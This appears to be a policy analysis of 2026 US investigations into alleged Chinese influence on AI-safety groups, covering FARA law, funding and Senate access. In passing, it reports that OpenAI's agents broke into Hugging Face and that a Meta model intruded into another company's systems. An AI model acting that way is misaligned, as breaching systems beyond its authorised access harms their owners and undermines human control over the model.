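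The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said he wanted to expose hidden funding without restricting protected speech. Its senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny. She also wanted Congress to examine Trump's foreign business relationships and his administration's handling of advanced chip exports.

### The letters of June

House Republicans had been investigating foreign money in American nonprofits before they took up AI. In February 2026 the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, held a hearing on threats "from Beijing and beyond". In May Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said some of the opposition to data centres was "foreign-sourced dark money coming in".

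On 4 June three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chairman Brett Guthrie, Bob Latta and John Joyce, made the first formal request in a letter to Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who head the president's council of science advisers. They asked for a briefing by 18 June on how the administration was investigating and responding to foreign influence campaigns. They wrote that evidence "strongly suggests" such campaigns were targeting American AI, according to Gizmodo. They based this on the reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power The Future.

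Sacks was a strange choice for an impartial briefing, since he had already accused a large American donor of spreading propaganda against AI. Trump also showed little enthusiasm for the letter. When a reporter asked him that day, three weeks after his summit with Xi, whether he was worried that China was funding the movement against data centres, he answered, "No, I'm not worried about it." According to Portuondo, he added that he had just had a great meeting with China, and that "they do things to us, and we do things to them". He did not deny that China was trying, but treated it as normal behaviour between rivals.

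On 10 June, the day OpenAI published its findings, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked acting attorney general Todd Blanche for a full investigation of "foreign influence efforts" against American AI infrastructure (Cotton, 2026). He sent a copy of the request to the director of the CIA. The only network he named was Singham's, and he complained that nobody in it had been charged under FARA. He accepted that Americans had valid worries about energy costs and said sensible regulation should protect communities.

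Cotton wrote to the Justice Department that various investigations had "found" the Chinese government to be the network's ultimate paymaster. The phrase comes from an accusation by the Delhi police in Lyman's report, and Cotton presented that accusation as an established finding. He may know of better evidence from his committee's work, but his two footnotes cite only Lyman's report and the 2023 New York Times article.

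Cotton also wrote that two of Sanders's four guests on the April panel were "Chinese government affiliates", including a professor from Tsinghua, which he called a crown jewel of military-civil fusion. Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. However, he placed the panel directly after the claim about $2 billion in foreign-funded grants, as if the same money had paid for it, and gave no evidence that it had. He did not mention Max Tegmark, David Krueger or the Future of Life Institute. Fox News asked Sanders, Xue and Zeng for comment on the letter's subject and received no answer.

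Fox News reported on 29 June that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups, and members of Congress cited the report in July. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. An investigation does not establish guilt. However, a grand jury can demand testimony and documents, including bank records and private messages that a think tank cannot obtain, so it could find out whether Singham received money or instructions from Beijing, which the published evidence does not settle.

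### From the July letter to the September notice

On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans sent Blanche a broader request. Gooden (2026) asked the department to find out whether advocates were disclosing money from adversarial governments, whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence, and whether agencies needed to coordinate better. He also asked whether any organisation advocating on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. He named Singham and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, and cited OpenAI's report on the fake posts, which had drawn almost no audience on X.

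His question about registration is the one most likely to affect a group that favours cooperation with China, because many people in AI safety have opinions about export controls. Under FARA, the topic of someone's advocacy matters only if they are acting for a foreign principal, so the Justice Department would have to examine each group's relations with foreigners to answer him, rather than list everybody who works on chips.

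Rep. Lance Gooden also introduced a narrower remedy in 2025, a bill that would require think tanks and nonprofits to disclose significant contributions from foreign governments and political parties, according to his office. A dialogue organiser that took money from a Chinese ministry would have to disclose it. The bill does not seem to cover private gifts such as those from Hansjörg Wyss and Vitalik Buterin.

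By September Trump had changed his tone. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he posted on 14 September, adding that only China was happy about it. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) collects this and several similar posts, including one in which Trump called people who say that AI will destroy the world revolutionaries "for a Bad and Evil Cause". That description fits AI safety campaigners better than homeowners worried about their electricity bills. Five days later he wrote that the government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for bad actors.

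Trump did not claim in these posts to have learned anything new since June. Soon afterwards he received Xi in Washington, and the two endorsed a channel for reporting AI incidents. He evidently saw negotiating with China over AI's dangers as different from listening to Americans who warn about them. A group that both negotiates with China and warns about AI could not be sure which of the two he would see it as doing.

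The Justice Department issued its notice on 16 September, two days after the first posts. Officials reminded the public that people who act in the United States as agents of a foreign principal or government must disclose this or risk civil and criminal penalties, and warned that the duty to disclose could apply to public demonstrations. They mentioned "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" among the methods foreign governments use to influence public debate, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*.

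A week later Jason Smith, who chairs Ways and Means, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, urged the Internal Revenue Service to examine China-linked money behind the opposition to data centres. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported the chairmen's allegation that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting tax-exempt nonprofits. The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption for breaking the tax rules without proving that the charity is anybody's agent. Losing the exemption could be as damaging as a prosecution for an organisation that depends on grants from American foundations.

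### Whether investigators have named an AI safety group

By early December 2026, no subpoena or charge against a cooperation-oriented AI safety group appears to have become public. Neither Cotton nor Gooden named such a group in his letter, though Cotton came closest by referring to the April panel. Senator Cruz's 2024 complaint about the Centre for the Governance of AI remains the clearest case of a member of Congress asking the Justice Department to look into an organisation in the field, but it concerned Britain rather than China.

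This absence is only moderate evidence that the groups have done nothing wrong. Investigators tend to look first at large sums of money, and the Safe AI Forum's known grants are far smaller than Singham's. Grand juries also work in secret, so prosecutors could have requested a group's records without announcing it. However, a group that received such a request would normally be free to disclose it, and none seems to have done so.

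In their letters of June and July, Cotton and the House Republicans asked the executive branch to investigate or to explain what it was doing. Mills (2026), in *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning*, wrote that they had "opened investigations", but the letters were not themselves investigations. Only the reported grand jury can compel the people under suspicion to answer, and its reported subject is Singham's funding.

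### What FARA requires

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda in the United States before the Second World War. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Act is meant to let the government and the public know the source of information that foreign agents use to influence American opinion and policy. A registered agent may still lobby and publish but must report the relationship and label the material. Deliberately failing to register is a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

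The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires a person to register when several conditions are met together. One is that there is a foreign principal, which need not be a government. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* lists foreign governments, parties and organisations, and Wiley's lawyers add private individuals abroad. A Tsinghua professor could therefore be a foreign principal even if he had never held an official post.

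The person must also be the principal's agent. The act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Agents and Propaganda* (2009), defines an agent as an employee or representative, or anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal or of a go-between that the principal mostly finances or controls. The word "request" is the hardest to apply, because colleagues make requests of each other all the time. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that it means something between a command and a plea. A Chinese scientist's remark that Congress ought to hear about a joint statement would probably not make the listener an agent, but carrying out a specific errand on behalf of the official who assigned it might.

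Finally, the agent must do one of the listed kinds of work for the principal inside the United States. The most relevant is political activity, which includes any attempt to influence officials or part of the public on American policy. Lobbying a senator counts, and an opinion article or a public event can too. The list also includes raising money for the principal and advising it on public relations.

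Some people who meet all these conditions are still exempt, including diplomats, lawyers who represent a client in court, and those whose work is purely commercial. Another exemption covers people engaged only in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic pursuits. This could include scientists who take part in dialogues, but under the department's rules anyone who engages in political activity loses the exemption. A meeting about methods for testing models would probably qualify, but one that ends with recommendations to governments, as the IDAIS meetings do, might not.

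Recent Justice Department opinions have continued to narrow some of the most important FARA exemptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. But in August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule that would widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms rely on, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). A scientific nonprofit would gain less from such a rule than an oil company or a lobbying firm would.

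Prosecutors sometimes use a second law, Section 951, which makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. They usually use it in cases that resemble espionage, and it has no registration system of its own. It applies only to agents of foreign governments or officials, so it would matter a great deal whether a partner like Xue was acting as a state adviser or as a professor.

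### A host who takes no money and no instructions

Suppose an American charity holds a public panel in Washington on the risk that people lose control of AI, and one of the speakers is a Chinese official. The charity pays for everything with American grants, chooses the subject and guests itself, and receives no instructions from China. It hopes Congress will take notice.

The official's government is a foreign principal, and the charity is trying to influence American policy. But the charity is not an agent, because it does nothing at the principal's order, request or direction. It therefore does not have to register, even if its opinions closely match Beijing's and Beijing is pleased with the event. The exemptions are irrelevant because they matter only to somebody who would otherwise be an agent.

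Small changes to the facts could alter the answer. If the official's ministry had asked the charity to call for the removal of Chinese laboratories from the Entity List, and the charity had agreed and taken the demand to congressional offices, it might have to register even if nobody paid it, because the act does not require payment. If a Chinese university had instead paid for the hotel at an earlier meeting in Shanghai, that alone would not make the charity an agent, since paying for a hotel is not an instruction and the meeting took place outside the United States. But prosecutors would certainly mention the payment if the charity later lobbied for something the university wanted.

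The cases the department has brought differ greatly from the first version of the panel. A former mayor in California pleaded guilty under Section 951 after running a website that posed as a local news service for Chinese Americans. According to another Wiley alert, *Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty to Acting as a Chinese Agent*, Chinese officials sent the mayor and an associate articles to publish, and the mayor made the changes they requested and told them how many people had read the pages. Investigators therefore had evidence of instructions, compliance and reports back, which is almost exactly what critics of the AI safety groups lack.

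The case of Sue Mi Terry is less comfortable for people who run dialogues. Prosecutors indicted Terry, a former CIA analyst who worked at think tanks, in 2024 for failing to register as an agent of South Korea. Much of what they described was ordinary work for a foreign policy expert, such as writing articles and talking to foreign officials. Prosecutors saw it as criminal because she allegedly gave intelligence officers information and advocacy in return for luxury handbags, expensive meals and money for her think tank (Mayer Brown, 2024). They also alleged that she published phrases that the South Korean government supplied.

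An indictment is only an accusation, but this one shows how prosecutors might build a case against a convener of talks with China. They could start with gifts, then look for a text that somebody in Beijing had drafted. Chinese participants help to draft any joint statement, so an organiser would be wise to keep the drafts to show who proposed each sentence and which Chinese proposals the Western scientists rejected.

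### Objections to the notice

Critics feared that the September notice would frighten people whom the law does not cover. Klippenstein, an independent journalist, argued that the administration had "declared war" on opponents of AI. He quoted its warning of criminal liability for people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power". Taken alone, that phrase would cover anyone who wants something China also wants. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) called the notice an attempt to criminalise dissent, referring to protests against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba.

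The two critics saw very different targets, which suggests how general the notice was. Klippenstein acknowledged that it identified no specific protests, and he connected it with AI mainly because of Trump's posts. The passages Wiley quoted state the law correctly, including the condition that a person must be acting as an agent, and the officials also recognised that free speech is protected. Headlines saying the government had labelled AI critics foreign agents therefore went beyond what the department had written.

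The critics still have a point about the effect. A lawyer will notice the word "agent", but a volunteer who reads about prison and demonstrations may not, especially in a week when the president is describing opponents of AI as traitors. The department also had little recent enforcement to point to. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct like traditional espionage. Wiley's lawyers thought the notice might mean that more cases were coming. *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026), a podcast for national security lawyers, treated the notice as an unusual step.

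Other decisions by the administration made the worry more reasonable. In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum on domestic political violence, known as NSPM-7. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), it directs the Justice Department to prosecute all federal crimes connected with the resulting investigations as fully as the law permits. A homeland security official told Klippenstein in 2025 that Singham was under scrutiny as part of that effort. Patel's *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists* (2026), written for the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, warned that false claims about foreign ties could let officials turn powers meant for groups like ISIS against Americans they dislike. Patel was writing about terrorism, but an accusation of serving Beijing could similarly enable intrusive investigation.

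An older complaint is that the law itself is too broad. In *Knight Institute's Amicus Brief in support of Defendant* (2025), the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sided with the defendant in the Terry case, which depends on how far FARA extends. The law can treat an unpaid request as the start of an agency relationship, which gives officials wide discretion over whom to pursue. Officials have used the law more since 2016, when the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the rarity of prosecutions. Covington's *FARA* (2026) counts several dozen criminal charges since then.

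Defenders of the law can rightly answer that voters ought to know about the Californian website. If they add that registration silences nobody, they underrate how much the label would harm a group whose usefulness depends on Washington believing it is independent. Few congressional offices would take advice on China policy from a registered agent of a Chinese university, even if the registration concerned a single conference.

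A group that wants certainty can describe a planned activity to the Justice Department and ask for an opinion on whether it must register. A favourable answer would protect the group better than any public denial. But the group would have to give prosecutors details of its Chinese contacts, and a scientist in Beijing already wary of China's espionage law might refuse to take part as a result.

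## Effects on funding and access in Washington

Accusations of serving Beijing, or of being fooled by it, could lead a group to lose donors and invitations even where the evidence is poor, because foundations and senators' offices do not need proof to cut contact. So far there is little public sign of this. Donors expected to spend much more on AI safety in 2026 than in 2025, and in September Sanders invited two scientists who had taken part in the IDAIS meetings to brief senators in private. But some losses go unrecorded, such as when a group decides not to send an application.

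### Grants to the groups

A brief search found no case of a group losing a grant because of its work with China, and no statement by staff about a donor withdrawing or growing cautious. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because foundations reject most proposals and seldom explain why in public, and a group that hopes to apply again has little reason to complain.

The closest thing to a loss of funding is the decrease in the Packard Foundation's grants to the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) for the IDAIS meetings, from $300,000 in 2025 to $150,000 in 2026. Both grants ran for 12 months, so a shorter term does not explain the difference, and the foundation gave no reason. The decrease is the first place to look for a possible effect of the accusations because it came in the same year as the April panel.

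The other details make a retreat less likely. Packard made the first grant under "Special Initiatives" and the second under a heading that covers democracy, rights and governance, which looks like one of its regular programmes. It would be unlikely to have moved the dialogues there if it wanted to distance itself from them. It also described the second grant as core support, which usually means money for an organisation's general running rather than for a single project. Packard may have expected other donors to pay more, or known that SAIF was planning fewer meetings. The foundation's list gives only the year, so the second grant may even predate the panel.

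SAIF also left FAR.AI, the research organisation that had housed it, on 1 May 2025. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, the two organisations had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, began the transfer once SAIF had obtained charitable status, and expected to stay in close contact. The move came about five weeks after the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on the Entity List, so somebody who knew only the dates could think the listing had damaged SAIF.

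SAIF's tax returns will not settle the matter soon, because the return for 2026, the first full calendar year after the transfer, would not normally be due until 2027.

Even less evidence is available for the other groups. Concordia AI names no donors, and an American congressman's opinion of it probably matters to few of the Asian companies that pay it consulting fees. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan were still publishing on Chinese AI policy at Carnegie in 2026, but their articles do not show who paid for the work or whether its budget changed.

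The Future of Life Institute gives money as well as receiving it, including through its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*. The fellowship has three winners in the class of 2025 and two in the class of 2026, four of them at European universities. The institute also offers to reimburse shortlisted candidates for their applications to up to five doctoral programmes. The drop from three students to two is too small to show a trend, and five students cost very little for an institute that received Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021. The institute does not appear to be hiding its interest in China, since it put the country in the fellowship's name.

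The 2021 gift also makes the institute a poor test of whether accusations frighten donors, because an organisation with large reserves can lose a supporter without cancelling anything.

### What the largest funder will pay for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most important donor. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its AI safety spending at $400 million across 226 grants in 2025 and expects it to reach $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to increase its figure from $60 million to $350 million over the same period. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and expected to give $250 million in 2026. The 2026 figures are forecasts, and some money may be counted in more than one funder's total, but double counting is unlikely to explain growth this large.

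Coefficient Giving's funding totals reveal very little about support for dialogues with China. Its average grant in 2025 works out at about $1.8 million, more than the roughly $1.2 million that Good Ventures has given SAIF in two grants, so the totals would barely change if SAIF lost all its funding. They do show that the attacks on AI safety donors, including the one by David Sacks in November 2025, did not stop the largest donor from planning to give more.

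Coefficient Giving's published rules do not single out China either. Its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, welcomed applications from individuals and organisations worldwide. Coefficient Giving excluded two kinds of proposal by subject: those without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, and those better suited to another of its calls. It also said it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A proposal for talks with Chinese scientists about loss of control would have met these conditions as easily as a proposal about American law.

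An open invitation does not show who received money, and a funder can be cautious without a written rule. The deadline also fell three months before the April panel, so the call cannot show how Coefficient Giving reacted to later events. Funders also have reasons unrelated to Beijing to hesitate over Concordia. Under American tax law, a private foundation that supports a foreign company has to monitor how the company spends the money, which is more work than giving to an American charity such as SAIF. Even if Concordia had no American donors, that would not prove the accusations had driven them away.

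### Meetings after the Entity List decision

The Wire China predicted that the listing of BAAI would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's dangers. The prediction was reasonable. Scientists may still discuss published research with BAAI's staff, but a university lawyer who is unsure which conversations would involve restricted technology may advise them to stay away. Confirming the prediction would require evidence of a cancelled visit, or of a scientist whose employer had told them to decline an invitation from BAAI.

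Contact with other Chinese partners continued. The IDAIS scientists met in Shanghai four months after the listing, and Carnegie co-hosted a workshop there that month. SAIF's staff visited Tsinghua in March 2026. The decision may have changed who attended such meetings.

BAAI's listing can also affect groups that avoid BAAI itself, because BAAI belongs to CnAISDA and an American who deals with that coalition may have to deal with a listed member. In June 2025, however, Singer and colleagues gave mainly broader reasons why CnAISDA might find it hard to work with the United States: the uncertain future of the American government's AI testing centre, the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities over its dangers, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. These obstacles would have existed even without accusations against American nonprofits.

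Falling attendance by officials would be hard to detect, because government employees join Track II talks in a private capacity and organisers often withhold names. Before the listing, Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only person from a leading American developer to sign an IDAIS statement, so the absence of such signatories from later statements would be little evidence that company staff had withdrawn.

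### The Senate briefing of September 2026

The best evidence that the accusations did not shut people out of Washington is an AI briefing for senators organised by Sanders, the senator at the centre of the dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the plan on 9 September 2026, and The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* described a private, bipartisan, one-hour session to be held on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme.

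Tegmark had signed the first IDAIS statement, and Hinton had met Shanghai's party secretary while in the city for a later dialogue. Both were still on the list, though anyone who searched for their names would have found their contact with China in minutes.

Sanders's 2026 invitation is better evidence that Tegmark kept his access in Washington than that he gained any. Tegmark had already given a statement to one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting. Sanders had defended the April panel against a cabinet secretary and was unlikely to drop Tegmark five months later. An invitation from one of the panel's critics would be much stronger evidence of Tegmark's standing. The advance reports do not name the Republicans who planned to come, so "bipartisan" could mean that one was expected or a dozen.

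Sanders's April panel was a public event about cooperation with China, with two Chinese guests. Responsible Statecraft remarked at the time that China had become "a dirty word" in Washington. His September session for senators was private, with speakers from North American institutions and a subject that began with an American company's failure. These changes may have made it politically safer. He may have learned from the criticism, or he may just have chosen people who could explain the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web noted that privacy removes some of the pressure to perform for cameras, which would be reason enough to close the session.

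Tegmark's access to senators does not necessarily mean that they heard the argument for the United States working with China. A pause on AI development was among the expected topics, and David Krueger had said in April that "what about China?" is the usual response to any such proposal, so senators may well have asked it. But the session was private, and outsiders cannot tell whether Tegmark repeated his case for cooperation or kept to American regulation.

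The Next Web described the speakers as having "no direct stake" in how the rules are written. This is too generous to Tegmark, whose institute campaigns for such rules, though he would not profit from them as an AI company might. Three days after the planned date, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported Tegmark's view that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines before they go on sale. The article appeared on Fox Business, whose sister channel Fox News had carried several of the attacks on the April panel.

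### Alarm in Congress

Congress had more urgent reasons to listen to the safety groups than any change in its views on China. In August, the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* described a letter in which Sanders cited the Hugging Face break-in and an intrusion by one of Meta's models into another company. He also mentioned that Stanford University scientists had used AI to design viruses that do not exist in nature. In September, people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat saying that Congress should "act with urgency".

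Some Republicans shared the alarm. Semafor reported in the week before the briefing that consensus was growing behind a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. Ted Cruz wrote that he was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. His 2024 complaint about the Centre for the Governance of AI evidently did not stop him from taking up one of the field's main concerns two years later, although he may have done so for different reasons.

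Semafor reported that advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff comments on the draft, but it did not name the groups. If one of them favoured cooperation with China, that would be better evidence of access than the briefing, because staff who ask for comments on a bill usually intend to use some of them. It would matter even more if that group had Chinese partners and the staff worked for a Republican.

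### The executive branch

The Senate briefing was scheduled for the same day as the Justice Department's notice about foreign agents, two days after President Trump's first posts about a conspiracy against AI. Hinton and Tegmark could therefore expect some senators to listen to them in the same week that the administration was making people like them sound disloyal. Access to Congress and access to the White House can change independently, so an organisation that depends on one may do badly while an organisation that depends on the other does well.

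Once Trump's Treasury secretary was discussing rogue AI agents with a Chinese vice-premier, American scientists could point to official policy when somebody objected in principle to contact with China. The talks also created demand for people who know which Chinese institutions test models and what Chinese officials mean by *anquan*. Sheehan, Singer and several people at SAIF know both.

It is unclear whether Scott Bessent's team asked any of them for help. The planned incident channel's resemblance to the Venice statement does not show that it did. A briefing paper, a calendar entry or an official's testimony would settle the question. Officials and advisers might both prefer to keep such advice quiet while the officials' colleagues are looking for foreign agents, so silence from both would not prove that the team never asked.

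### What the groups changed

Since 2025, the groups have seemed less defensive in their public choices than the accusations might suggest. After BAAI's listing, IDAIS held its next meeting in Shanghai, when it could have chosen a less contentious location such as Singapore or Geneva. SAIF's project descriptions for new researchers still mention agreements between the United States and China. Concordia has written a safety framework with Z.AI, even though the company is on the Entity List.

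Some precautions that look like responses to what Bessent and Tom Cotton said in 2026 were taken years earlier. The 2023 guide by Oliver Guest and his co-writers advised keeping military uses of AI mostly off the agenda, and in 2024 Concordia denied being government-funded. These precautions may be reactions to suspicion that the groups expected, since the guide also warned of it. An organisation that prepares for an accusation before anyone makes it will change little afterwards, even if fear of the accusation has shaped its work from the beginning.

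Support for export controls is similarly hard to interpret. Singer and others refuse to trade chips for safety promises. This position helps anyone accused of naivety, but it is also what a person would conclude from the Geneva talks. To show that the position is a tactic, a critic would have to find a writer who supported such a trade before it became embarrassing and then dropped it without giving a reason.

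Examples of groups not mentioning China are easier to find. After the Hugging Face incident, the Future of Life Institute and dozens of other groups signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, a letter that called for a congressional investigation and stronger federal oversight. The letter appealed to American leadership and did not mention China or international talks. It referred to hackers who had used Anthropic's Claude the year before, apparently in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but called them only "threat actors".

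A group anxious to prove its toughness on Beijing would have had every reason to say who the hackers were, though a critic might still call the omission evasive. Public Citizen published the letter, and a text that has to satisfy environmental groups, voice actors and computer scientists will leave out a good deal. The institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause did not mention China either. The Senate briefing and the more recent letter both suggest that the institute can get a hearing by talking about American companies. That may tempt it to leave China to others, whether or not anyone has accused it of anything.

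### Separating the causes

It is hard to attribute any of these changes to the accusations because so much else happened around the same time. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and BAAI's listing followed two months later. The attacks on Sanders's panel began in April 2026, and the inquiries into foreign influence grew over the summer, while AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. A foundation that cut a grant in June 2026 could have been worried about an investigation, disappointed with the dialogues, or more interested in technical research after the latest incident.

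The causes can also offset each other. Alarm about AI probably increased demand for speakers like Tegmark while the accusations reduced it in some offices. If so, he could receive more invitations than the year before and still have lost several because of the accusations. Similarly, a donor with two and a half times as much to spend can increase a group's grant while giving it a smaller share of the budget than it would once have received.

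A fairer test would compare SAIF with AI safety organisations of a similar size that have no Chinese partners. If their income and invitations rose after April 2026 while SAIF's fell, the China connection would be a much more likely explanation than the change of president or the general mood. There are so few such groups that one large grant could distort the comparison. Interviews with people who refused funding or access would help more, especially a foundation officer who rejected a proposal for a dialogue or a Republican aide who decided against inviting its organisers.
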